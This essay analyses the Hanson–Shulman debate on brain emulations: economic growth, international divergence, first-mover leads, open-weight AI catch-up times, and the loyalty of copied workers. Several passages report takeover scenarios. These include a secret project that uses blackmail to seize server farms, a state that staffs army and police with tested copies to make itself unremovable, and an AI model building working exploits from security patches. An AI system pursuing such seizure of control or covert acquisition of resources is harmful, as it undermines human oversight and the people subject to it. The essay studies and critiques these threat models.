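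Hanson meant these numbers to be conservative. Raising the exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to under six months, while leaving some jobs open only to humans lengthens it to 27 months. In a version where machines take over jobs gradually, their share of all job types could rise from a quarter to three quarters in four years. The summary of a later talk, *What if Cheap Emulations?* (Hanson, 2023), puts the whole transition at less than a decade.

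The result depends heavily on computers getting cheaper. Putting slower price falls into Hanson's formulas gives this:

| Computer prices halve every | Growth before | Growth after | Output then doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 21% | 3.4 years |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% | 5.6 years |
| never | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

If prices stopped falling altogether, copying would raise growth by about half, to the rate Hanson started from. (That row also reflects his assumption that doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. With weaker diminishing returns the figure would be higher.)

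The best-known claim, that the economy could double in weeks or months, comes from a different argument. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since industrialisation. If the next jump is as large as the last two, he wrote, the economy will double in between a week and a month. A jump of that size, to 60 to 250 times today's growth rate, would actually give a doubling time of three weeks to three months. The pattern also rests on only two earlier jumps, neither of which involved copied workers.

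### What could slow growth down

Caplan, reviewing *The Age of Em* on Econlib, called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if emulation even doubled the world's growth rate. One of the book's arguments for such fast growth is that some 3D printers can print half their own parts in three days, so a printer might reproduce itself in one to five weeks, depending on how long the other half takes. Caplan replied that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning rules alone could stop growth like this, and natural resources and good sites are limited. If emulations do any crucial task badly, humans will have to do it at their usual pace. Hanson expects the emulation economy to take off in the few places that welcome it, and those places to dominate the world soon afterwards. But even these places regulate a lot, as Caplan says, and they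 still need power stations.

Hanson's growth model assumes that new capital of every kind is available as soon as somebody pays for it. A doubling time of 18 months is hard to reconcile with mines, chip factories and power lines that take longer than that to build.

Physical work is the most obvious bottleneck. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, borrows a point about algorithms from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine tenths of a process can go faster and one tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Hanson guesses that a fifth of the work is physical. If desk work became free and instant but the physical part still needed as much human labor as before, output could rise at most fivefold. That would be an enormous gain, but it is little more than two doublings, after which growth would slow again.

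Hanson's equation has no such ceiling because it lets firms make up for one scarce input with more of another. The key question is therefore how easily they can do that. Nordhaus (2015), in *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, made this the central question about rapid growth, and his tests on the data of the time suggested that such growth wasn't near. In their work on AI and growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones stress inputs that are "essential and yet hard to improve". Emulations could operate robot bodies, so the physical fifth would not stay fixed, but it would shrink only as fast as factories could make the bodies.

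Research might slow down too. Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI would quickly leave humans far behind, and sets aside weaker claims about the economy. His evidence still matters here because Hanson's growth rates depend on computers getting cheaper. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. Thorstad takes this as a sign that good ideas get harder to find, whoever is looking for them. But the chip industry kept up the pace by adding researchers and money, and copying is a very cheap way to add researchers. Copying would help until chipmakers reached physical limits, and by Thorstad's account the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

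Models in which progress speeds up with experience are too sensitive to small changes in their assumptions to be much use for forecasting. In Hanson's version, lowering the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, there is no steady growth rate.

Bill Woolsey, one of Caplan's readers, asked what the emulations would produce every month, and for whom. Hanson answered in the comments that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications. Demand would therefore last as long as owners preferred more computers to more consumption. A government could tax or commandeer this output, but most of its citizens would receive little of it unless they owned shares.

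Economic growth several times faster than today's seems plausible if computers keep getting cheaper and robots can do most physical work, but the case for an economy that doubles every month is very weak.

### Which countries would gain and which would lose

Even with slow growth, income would change hands. In Hanson's example, the quarter of output that had gone to human workers goes to the owners of computers instead. He expected the wealth of people who own land, or the firms that build and supply the machines, to grow about as fast as the economy. In 1994 he argued that nearly everyone could gain if people held some of every kind of asset, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations. Countries are far from such broad ownership. A rich country's pension funds may own shares in chip companies, but the main asset of most families in a poor country is their ability to work.

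In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) modelled a rich and a poor country that at first differ only in how productively they use their resources. They define "robots" as any capital that closely replaces labour, including AI. Wages are higher in the rich country, so its firms use more robots and gain more when robots improve. Investors then move money out of the poor country to pay for robots in the rich one, and the poor country's output can fall for a time. In an extended version where robots replace mainly unskilled workers, the poor country's exports lose value and its income can fall permanently.

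The same authors found that countries with higher wages do use more industrial robots. Across 43 countries in 2010, a country with 10 per cent higher wages had about 17 per cent more robots per manufacturing worker. But middle-income countries' share of the world's robots rose from about 5 per cent in 2010 to almost 24 per cent in 2016, largely because of China, so a country doesn't have to be rich to automate quickly.

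Emulated workers would probably first hurt countries that export services such as programming, accounting or call-centre work. Hanson thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers', so these countries could lose their markets while one that sews shirts was still doing fairly well. The shirt exporter would keep that advantage until robot bodies got cheap.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how a country can lose outright while the world gets richer. In their model a poor country sells only labour, and the world combines labour with capital:

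Y = K^α L^(1−α).

Automation raises α, the share of income that goes to capital. Suppose there are two units of capital for each unit of labour and α rises from 0.35 to 0.5. World output rises by 11 per cent, but the wage falls by 15 per cent, and so does the income of a country that has only labour to sell. If capital were much more plentiful, the wage would rise, because labour would be the scarce input.

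A country that pays for imported food by exporting cheap labour loses that income when its customers switch to copies. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that this could push people who are already poor below subsistence. A reader of Caplan's review, posting as ChrisA, doubted that anyone could lose, because if the owners of emulations refuse to trade with everyone else, everyone else is no worse off than before, and if they do trade, both sides gain. This would be right for a country that had never traded with the owners, but the labour exporter loses trade it already had. Within one country, the government could tax the winners to compensate the losers, but no world government exists to do this between countries.

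In the longer run, natural resources could matter more than chips. If machines can fully replace workers, their owners keep building them until the return on a machine falls to normal. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, all the gains from higher productivity then go to the owners of whatever is in fixed supply. For emulated workers, that might mean copper, or sites with cheap power and cooling. A country with a lead in chips would have to keep buying more to stay ahead, while a country with a river that can supply power and cooling might collect rent without further investment. Not every resource exporter would benefit, though, because better technology can also reduce the need for a resource. Korinek and Stiglitz expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earths.

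They also expect market power to favour a few "superstar countries" that lead in AI and collect monopoly profits from everyone else. International Monetary Fund research on present-day AI gives some support to the worry about divergence. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, conclude that AI will probably raise growth more in rich countries than in low-income ones, even if low-income countries prepare better for it and get better access to data and technology. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, put more weight on skills. For economies below a threshold of human capital, they recommend making AI cheaper to learn and use, as well as easier to get.

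Emulated workers would arrive already trained, so a country with too few doctors or engineers could rent copies of excellent ones, at least for work done at a screen. If several owners offered good templates, the rent would be close to the cost of hardware and power, and the country would keep most of the benefit. A single owner could charge almost as much as the country would otherwise pay for human experts.

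## Could the first developer pull far ahead of everyone else?

The only owner of good templates could charge a lot for them, so it matters how long it would have no competitors. The owner might stay ahead for a very long time if its copies could improve emulation itself. Hanson and Shulman argued about this in blog posts and comments in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange as part of a longer debate between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself so fast ("foom") that nobody else could keep up.

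### Hanson's case for a short lead

In his post "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson found it hard to see how the first developer could get much more than a year ahead. He described a race among investors, in which dozens of groups would try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, and investors would then put far more money into the whole field. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could copy the successful method without starting again.

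The leader would then have to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expected engineers to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude quite easily. Further cuts would be much harder and come mainly from small improvements. The leader would start selling copies as soon as they undercut the wages of some profession, even at the risk of more leaks, because the revenue would be too large to resist. The first project to emulate a brain, the first to sell copies, and the one that eventually made them very cheap might be different projects. The winner could earn trillions of dollars. Its home country might even become as dominant as Britain once was, which would still fall short of ruling the whole world.

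Hanson argued that a pioneer's lead depends on how easily its advances leak to others. In his account, humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because useful genes could not pass from one species to the other. Farming and industry gave their pioneers much smaller leads because other people could watch and imitate them.

Hanson's favourite example of a team that tried to improve its own tools was Douglas Engelbart's group. Engelbart saw in 1962 how computers could help people build better computers, and in 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. He had the main ideas years before anyone else, but according to Hanson, useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. An emulation project would also depend on outsiders, because it would buy chips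 and microscopes from companies that could sell them to its rivals too.

### Shulman's feedback loop

Shulman replied the same day with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". He starts from the moment when an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire. From then on, the project can get as many trained researchers as it has hardware for. Shulman uses three quantities:

- s is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving emulation;
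- h is the amount of computing hardware the project has;
- e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as s rises.

Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s).

Shulman didn't specify how e depends on s. A simple choice is e = a·s^β, where a is a constant and β measures how well research pays off. Doubling the stock of knowledge then multiplies efficiency by 2^β, and knowledge grows at the proportional rate

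g = a·h·s^(β−1).

If β is below 1, this rate falls as knowledge accumulates, so progress continues but slows. If β is 1, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If β is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, and the equation gives infinite knowledge on a finite date. In reality, the project would hit some physical limit before then.

These cases affect a rival very differently. Suppose g starts at 1 per year, so the copies initially add knowledge fast enough to double the stock in a year. A rival with the same hardware starts from the same point one year later and learns nothing from the leader. The table shows how many times more researchers the leader can run per unit of hardware.

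| β | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 27 times | equation fails after 2 years |

With β at 0.5, the rival has almost caught up after ten years. With β at 1, the leader keeps the same proportional advantage indefinitely. With β at 1.5, the leader's advantage grows until it runs out of improvements to make. If efficiency can rise at most a thousandfold, the leader reaches that limit after about 22 months, when it is 216 times as efficient as its rival. The rival reaches the limit a year later, and the advantage is gone unless the leader has used that year to get something more durable, such as most of the world's chips.

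Shulman wrote that ten times more hardware could turn steady growth into an explosion. In his equation, though, a project with ten times the hardware only goes through the same stages ten times as fast, so its progress still slows down if β is below 1.

Even so, speed can matter a great deal. Suppose a government takes a quarter of today's AI chips (about 10 million H100-equivalents), and better software has reduced the hardware needed for each emulation to 100 chips, which cost $200 an hour. It could run 100,000 copies, far fewer than the "many millions" Shulman expected. If they can still run at five times human speed, they do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a year. A project that had employed 1,000 people for ten years would have accumulated only 10,000 researcher-years, so g would start at 50 per year instead of 1. Even with β at 0.5, the government would be 26 times as efficient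 as a rival that started a year later with the same hardware. After another year, it would be only twice as efficient as the rival.

Nobody has measured β for emulation. Shulman is optimistic because a few thousand humans would still have been making good progress when the copies took over, so a far larger workforce should be able to make much more. This is plausible for the first few doublings of efficiency but is little evidence about later ones. Hanson expects the easy savings to come first, which would mean that β starts high and then falls. The equation also assumes that 100,000 copies working side by side achieve 100,000 times as much as one. But copies of a few people share blind spots, and each experiment on a running emulation uses hardware that could have run a researcher.

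### Would rivals be unable to pay for their own research?

Hanson replied that Shulman had confused having wealth with having an advantage at getting more of it. If a copy costs $50 an hour to run and customers would pay $200 an hour for its work, each hour it spends on the firm's own research costs the firm $200 in lost sales. A rival with no emulations can hire a human researcher for the same $200. The leader is richer, but an hour of research costs it as much as it costs anyone else. Hanson added that if supplying yourself at cost were such an advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to buy from each other at cost. Instead, he said, conglomerates usually become more efficient when they break up.

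This works well for a firm that has a customer for every copy, but less well for a firm with 100,000 copies of the same few engineers, because renting them all out would push the price down towards $50. Rivals would also struggle to hire that many human experts in such a small field, and a leader could refuse to rent its copies to them.

The economist James Miller made a related point about money. Suppose firm A can run emulations cheaply and firm B can't yet. Each dollar A spends then brings in more revenue than each dollar B spends. But if investors expect B to make a profit in the long run, they will lend B whatever it needs, so A's revenue gives A no financial advantage.

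Shulman answered that this requires secure contracts and property rights. A lender has to believe it will be repaid, but if one firm's research took off, the courts might no longer be able to make that firm pay. Borrowing would also attract governments' attention. Shulman thought that even a firm interested only in profit would prefer to keep its method secret for a while and improve it, since selling copies early would help competitors enter its most profitable markets.

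Miller's argument leaves out the time B needs to catch up. Investors can pay for B's chips and salaries, but B still has to work out what A already knows, and the table above assumed that the rival had as much hardware as the leader. The weakness in Shulman's argument is that if lenders doubt that anyone will honour contracts after a breakthrough, A will find it hard to borrow too.

Shulman suggested other ways for a secret project to get hardware. Fast copies could write music, books and computer games, which the project would sell online without saying who had made them. Or the project could approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives anonymously, prove its capabilities by producing complex original text within moments of a request, and use promises, persuasion or blackmail to get access to their server farms. This second plan seems far-fetched, and each person contacted could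 leak the secret.

Hanson conceded that the order in which the technologies arrive could matter a lot. In "Total Tech Wars", a post from a week later, he accepted that one group could gain enormous wealth if it alone made the last breakthrough in modelling the brain while a large hardware overhang already existed. He thought a smoother transition was possible if everyone had to wait for computers to improve. On present evidence, an overhang looks more likely.

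Miller's own post, "Billion Dollar Bots", describes how the world might get a warning. The first emulation could be slow and very expensive, built for prestige. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of off-peak hardware for a thousand hours, long enough to prove that the emulation worked. (At the 2026 estimate, a thousand hours would cost only $20 million to $80 million.) After that, everyone would expect cheap emulations within their lifetimes, and Miller thought governments would spend trillions of dollars to get them.

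### Why a state might seize the firm

Shulman did not expect a successful firm to stay independent for long. By Hanson's own account, emulations would push wages below what humans need to live on. They would also soon outnumber humans, upset the military balance, and force democracies to either deny them the vote or hand power to them. Shulman very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology in private hands. He thought governments were less likely to do so than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles.

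Hanson thought the comparison to nuclear weapons was wrong. Nuclear weapons are good only for war, whereas emulations would be another way to produce things at lower cost, and firms and countries would adopt them because they were profitable. Governments usually let companies sell such technologies even when they put many people out of work.

The AI industry so far gives Hanson some support. In late 2026 the leading developers are still companies that sell to the public, even though many people expect their products to replace a large share of human work. But Shulman was talking about a firm that had already succeeded and a president who understood what it had done, and governments may act very differently once both are true.

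If Shulman is right, a firm's lead will last only until the state that controls its buildings decides to take over. The firm would have a weaker bargaining position than most technology companies. A government that seizes an ordinary software company can lose its engineers, who are free to resign. Much of an emulation firm's expertise would be stored in templates, which the government could restart the same day, provided the copies were willing to work for it. The firm could spread its data centres over several countries so that no one government could take everything, but then several governments could each take a complete template.

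A government that seized the leading firm could also make a national lead last longer. In Hanson's account, knowledge spreads largely because firms seeking revenue sell their products to whoever will pay. The government could stop those sales, and whether it would is central to more recent work on the same question.

### Could a country win by growing faster?

Shulman's scenario ends with a national project taking control of the planet. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes a more peaceful way for a leading country to become dominant, by growing until it produces nearly everything. Davidson writes about AGI, but his main argument applies to any worker that an owner can copy, as long as robots can do the physical work.

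Countries that all grow at the same constant rate stay the same size relative to each other. Once an economy can build its own workers, the growth rate itself may keep rising. Davidson illustrates this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is the same constant for everyone. Larger economies grow faster in this equation, just as the project with more knowledge does in Shulman's model when β is above 1. If one country's output is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent a year, it is about 14 years ahead. Now let both speed up along the same path until output doubles every two years. The leader is still 14 years ahead, but that is now seven doublings, so its economy is 128 times as large.

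Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the rest of the world had the same technology and traded among itself, it would be the larger economy and would outgrow the United States. So a country or group of countries must start with more than half of world output to pull far ahead. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 72 per cent. This comparison is generous, since Britain took four centuries and started from a very small share. The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half of world output.

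No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, for example, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about building the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson responds that a country with most of the world's output could absorb the loss if it grew fast enough to recover within a few years or even weeks. It could also end trade gradually.

Davidson takes diffusion much more seriously. Laggards can copy what the leader has to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made the United States richer. Davidson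 concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks those most likely to attempt this are a bloc of allies trying to leave authoritarian countries behind and a small group that has seized power in the leading country.

Davidson's other argument is that a country with a temporary lead could claim resources that nobody owns yet, and so stay ahead after everyone else had caught up with its technology. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and the leading country could claim much of the rest. If countries claimed resources in proportion to their output, their claims would preserve a lead without increasing it. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

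Davidson also considers a single company, which would be better coordinated than a country and less tempted by sales that help its competitors. To overtake everyone else combined, it would need more than half the world's physical capital, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. Starting from $1 trillion, the company would get there in nine months if its factories and robots could double in number every month. Davidson estimates one doubling a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, and it would have to keep its monopoly and fend off its own government throughout. He calls this plausible but unlikely, though he later raised his estimate of the likelihood because AI might be far beyond human level by the time the company started to build.

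Critics think Davidson gives too much weight to diffusion. If the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than technology does today, a six-month lead is worth 50 years of ordinary progress. If human engineers in another country need a year to take apart a new robot and copy it, their copy will be a century of ordinary progress out of date. Fewer people would also know the leader's secrets, because most of the research staff would be software. Davidson responds that the followers will have capable AI of their own, so copying will speed up along with inventing. The two sides disagree mainly about how good the followers' workers will be while the leader is ahead.

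The critics' point is weaker if the leader has to cooperate with existing companies. A firm like ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Foreign governments could tax the factories on their soil. Economic size alone would not let the leader control a country with nuclear weapons, at least until the leader found a way to disarm it.

### When a lead fades and when it grows

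A RAND report puts these forces into a single model. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and only two gaps matter. Call the technology gap X and the usage gap Z (both in logarithms). With the letters changed to avoid confusion with Shulman's model, the equations are

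dX/dt = −c₁X + qZ

dZ/dt = pX − c₂Z.

Here c₁ and c₂ are the rates at which the gaps would close if left alone, q is how much wider use improves the technology, and p is how much better technology widens its use. Once the leader's initial head start is over, its lead fades only if

c₁ + c₂ > 0 and c₁c₂ > pq.

Suppose each gap would shrink by about 20 per cent a year if left alone, so that c₁c₂ is 0.04. If p and q are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the lead shrinks towards zero. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, and the lead grows by about 10 per cent a year. The lead can grow this way even without self-improving research. A shortage of hardware can slow the leader down at first, but the leader may also use its extra income to buy chips faster than the follower can.

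Shulman's β fits into these equations. For two rivals with equal hardware and a small gap between them, his model makes the technology gap grow at the rate (β − 1)g. If the follower closes the gap by copying at a rate c, the lead shrinks only if

c > (β − 1)g.

If β is 1.5 and g is 1 per year, copying would have to close the gap at a rate of 50 per cent a year. With the government's 100,000 fast copies, g starts at 50 per year, and copying alone would have to halve the gap about every ten days. This is essentially the critics' objection to Davidson.

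Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with different values. The leader's advantage eventually faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the gap grew so slowly that the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how often leads faded, but it made extreme gaps more common. Research was self-reinforcing (c₁ was negative) in 96 per cent of the runs with a hundredfold gap.

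These percentages depend heavily on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, so they are not forecasts. The rate at which the technology gap feeds on itself could be anything from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. That assumption alone made research reinforce itself in about five runs out of eight. The upper end comes from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster, combined with guesses about how much of that advantage would persist. The feedback strengths p and q could each be anything from 0 to 1, and there is no evidence for either. The rates also stay constant for 20 years, so the leader never runs out of easy improvements, although Hanson expects it to.

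Sytsma tested what a follower could still do after the leader had become five times richer. The strongest package of measures to slow the leader prevented a hundredfold gap in only about 12 per cent of cases when research reinforced itself, compared with 93 per cent when it did not. If Shulman is right about the feedback loop, other countries would therefore have to act while the leader's advantage still looked small.

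### How quickly do rivals copy AI?

AI developers offer the best current evidence on how fast a leader's rivals catch up. Some companies sell access to their models but keep the weights, the numbers that make up a model, private (closed models). Others, many of them Chinese, publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model (open-weight models). The delay before an open-weight model matches a closed one roughly measures how quickly capabilities spread.

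In December 2026 that delay was about three months. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, compared each open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same score on a fixed set of tests. According to a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the closed models had improved. Most models in the comparison were two to six months behind at release.

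Other estimates are somewhat longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a figure of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. The UK's AI Security Institute put the delay at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?* found a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. All these figures compare released models, so they miss any lead that a company keeps to itself.

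This is faster than the year Hanson allowed, in an industry with enormous rewards for staying ahead. It also counts against Shulman's idea that a project could safely earn money by selling its copies' work online. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that many information companies sell services while keeping their files private. Closed AI companies already do this, and their rivals are still only months behind.

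In the example with β at 1.5 and a thousandfold limit on efficiency, cutting the rival's delay from a year to four months reduces the leader's greatest advantage from 216-fold to 19-fold. That is still large, and a four-month delay matters more as progress speeds up. *On Kimi K3* puts the earlier Kimi model about six months behind and makes a similar point, that the gap is shorter than before but more now happens in each month.

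A secret emulation project would be harder to copy, because rivals in AI learn a lot from what the leaders announce and sell. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI announced its first one, o1. A secret project would make no such announcement. AI developers can also train a new model on a better model's answers, which "On Kimi K3" considers clearly part of Kimi K3's success. Nobody outside a secret project could talk to its copies, and even if they could, a program trained on an engineer's answers would not be an emulation of her.

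Stealing an emulation would help a rival more than imitating the project, because the rival would get a working engineer along with what she knew about the project. The files may also be getting harder to defend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A rival could therefore have good tools for breaking in even if it were well behind in emulation.

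Anyone who has the file also needs enough chips to run it. Tom's Hardware notes that most people who download Kimi K3 cannot run it, since Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips. One emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 by the 2026 estimate. A small country that stole a template might be able to run a single copy and question it, while a country with large data centres could put thousands of copies to work.

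Secrets can also leak through a project's suppliers and staff. In 2008 Shulman noted that some firms keep technical secrets for months and some armies keep them much longer. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atom bomb, hid its work fairly well from Nazi Germany but not from the Soviet Union, because many of its scientists sympathised with communism. He concluded that secrecy depends a good deal on whether the people involved support the project's aims.

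A lead of a few months to a year seems the best guess for a firm that sells copies or their services. A government project that sold nothing could plausibly stay ahead for longer. A firm needs customers or lenders to pay for its hardware, and both create leaks, whereas a government can use taxes and requisition the chips. A state with large data centres on its own territory is therefore the most likely to get a long lead, whether it develops emulation itself or takes it from a firm that developed it first.

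## Would copies be loyal, and what would loyal copies do to governments?

A government that took over an emulation firm would have the firm's templates and chips but would still need the copies to obey. Shulman thinks a group of copies could be more loyal than any human army or civil service. Hanson doubts that loyalty on that scale would be worth its cost. If Shulman is even partly right, rulers would depend much less on the people they govern. Several writers raised the same worry about AI in 2025.

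### How a superorganism would work

Shulman's 2010 paper starts with productivity. An employer who regularly saved an emulation's state could find the moment when she was working best and start every short job from there, like the hospital that deletes its tired surgeon and restarts her rested. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the emulation would first learn the material, and the employer would then save her again and divide the job among copies of that state.

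This requires many deletions. A thousand workstations running at five times human speed, on jobs that would each take a human an hour, would create and delete 840,000 copies a week. A copy who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape, but members of a superorganism would accept deletion because it served aims they all shared.

Shulman doesn't think such people would be hard to find. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is the continuation of your memories and character. On that view, being replaced by a copy saved the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Shulman acknowledges that the survey asked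 about a person's successor, not sibling copies. Someone who accepts Parfit's view in theory may also feel differently with an hour to live. Others might regard deletion as death but still accept it for a cause. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times, provided other copies could carry on with her life.

Saving and deleting copies could improve training too. An employer could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, use the best performer as the next template and delete the rest. Some methods would work only on that person's mind, so the gains would build up within a single family of copies.

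All the copies started from one saved state begin with the same motives, so a government could learn how loyal they all are at the start by testing some of them. It could give them psychological tests, put them in staged situations and examine the running software directly. In the 2008 exchange reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman added that it could test copies to destruction.

Suppose testers offer an emulated border guard a bribe in a thousand different ways, restoring her saved state each time so that every offer is her first. If she never accepts, and the offers are a fair sample of those she will meet at work, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that she would accept fewer than about 3 in 1,000. If a million copies of her each received one such offer, about 3,000 could still accept. And because the guards are copies of the same person, an offer that worked on one would probably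 work on most of the others.

People also change, and copies in different jobs would change in different ways. Shulman's remedy is for the employer to delete each copy before her loyalties have time to shift, then start a fresh one from the tested state.

Competition would then spread the arrangement. Suppose an ordinary emulation produces $10 worth of work an hour on hardware that rents for $10. A superorganism that gets 50 per cent more work from the same hardware can pay up to $15 for it. As it expands, the rent rises above $10 and ordinary emulations can no longer afford to run. A superorganism could also stick to an agreed limit on copying without a court to enforce it. Even a selfish person might start a superorganism, because someone who is about to become two copies and cares equally about both will want them to care about each other.

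Shulman expects the same pressure between countries. A country that protected its workers from deletion would fall behind one that didn't, and if economies doubled every few weeks, it would fall behind almost at once. He concludes that only a singleton could reliably prevent this. But the case for such rapid growth is weak, and with slower growth a country could probably keep its protections for a long time, much as countries with strict labour laws do today.

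### One mind as army, police force and civil service

A government could fill every post in its army, police force and civil service with copies of one tested emulation. Shulman writes that with enough hardware, it could assign a copy to each resident. The copies might enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian one, depending on the values of the person the government had scanned.

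His 2008 comments describe how this might happen. A state with a large share of the world's computing hardware develops emulation in secret. It scans only a few people, chosen for intelligence, expertise and loyalty. Some of their copies control military robots and vehicles, others watch the population, and the rest work on improving emulation. Human citizens can no longer overthrow the government, and foreign powers can attack only at the risk of nuclear war.

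Hardware would be a serious obstacle at first. A country with 10 million H100-equivalents could run at most 1,000 copies today, about enough to staff a small ministry. With software a thousand times more efficient, a country with that hardware and 40 million residents could run 6 to 25 copies per 1,000 residents. Most countries manage with a few police officers per 1,000. A government could therefore watch people very closely long before it had one copy per resident, although this would use all its chips and it would still need people or robots to make arrests. Ordinary AI could do much of the watching with far less hardware.

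An army copied from a single mind would be vulnerable if a rival stole the template. The rival could run the same loyalty tests, trying lies, threats and offers on its own copies until one worked, and then use it on the whole army at once. Human officers differ too much for any single trick to work on all of them. Using several templates would reduce the danger, but the government would then have several sets of loyalties to manage.

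Firms could use loyal copies too. Shulman suggested in 2008 that a chief executive might have close friends and relatives scanned and then test their loyalty. A company staffed by such copies would leak fewer secrets, including those the public ought to know.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson first responded by asking, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" He expected firms to choose the first people to scan for their sanity and earning power, and he doubted that such people would be loyal enough to hold a strong cartel together. Shulman replied that the copies would know what was at stake if their cartel broke up. He said they could settle disagreements by voting, enforce the results on each other, and regularly return to a saved state so that they didn't drift apart.

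Twins are a poor comparison for copies that an employer replaces every week, because twins share genes but not memories, and by adulthood they have lived separate lives for decades. They are better evidence about copies that run for years. Even then, starting out identical may do little to make copies loyal to one another. A thousand copies of a married engineer would all remember the same husband, but they couldn't all live with him. One of Hanson's readers made the related point that copies who all put themselves first have the same values but would gain little of a superorganism's advantage.

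Hanson replied at greater length in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that in both living things and human organisations, small units share values more strongly than large ones. The parts of a brain work together better than the members of a species, and a team is more united than a nation. He thought this was because values are hard to separate from the rest of a mind. As the parts of a large system adapt to different tasks, their values change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

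He also thought that returning to a single template would waste what the copies had learned. If copies can't be merged, a tax inspector and a submarine officer from the same template can't combine their experience. The best all-rounder may be much worse at either job than a specialist. Evolution has already made people good at working in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

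Hanson argued that ordinary contracts could mostly replace loyalty. An emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would start with a certain sum and end when the money ran out. This requires people who will peacefully accept such a deal, which is much less demanding than devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other families of copies, and extending those rights to copies within a family would take little extra effort.

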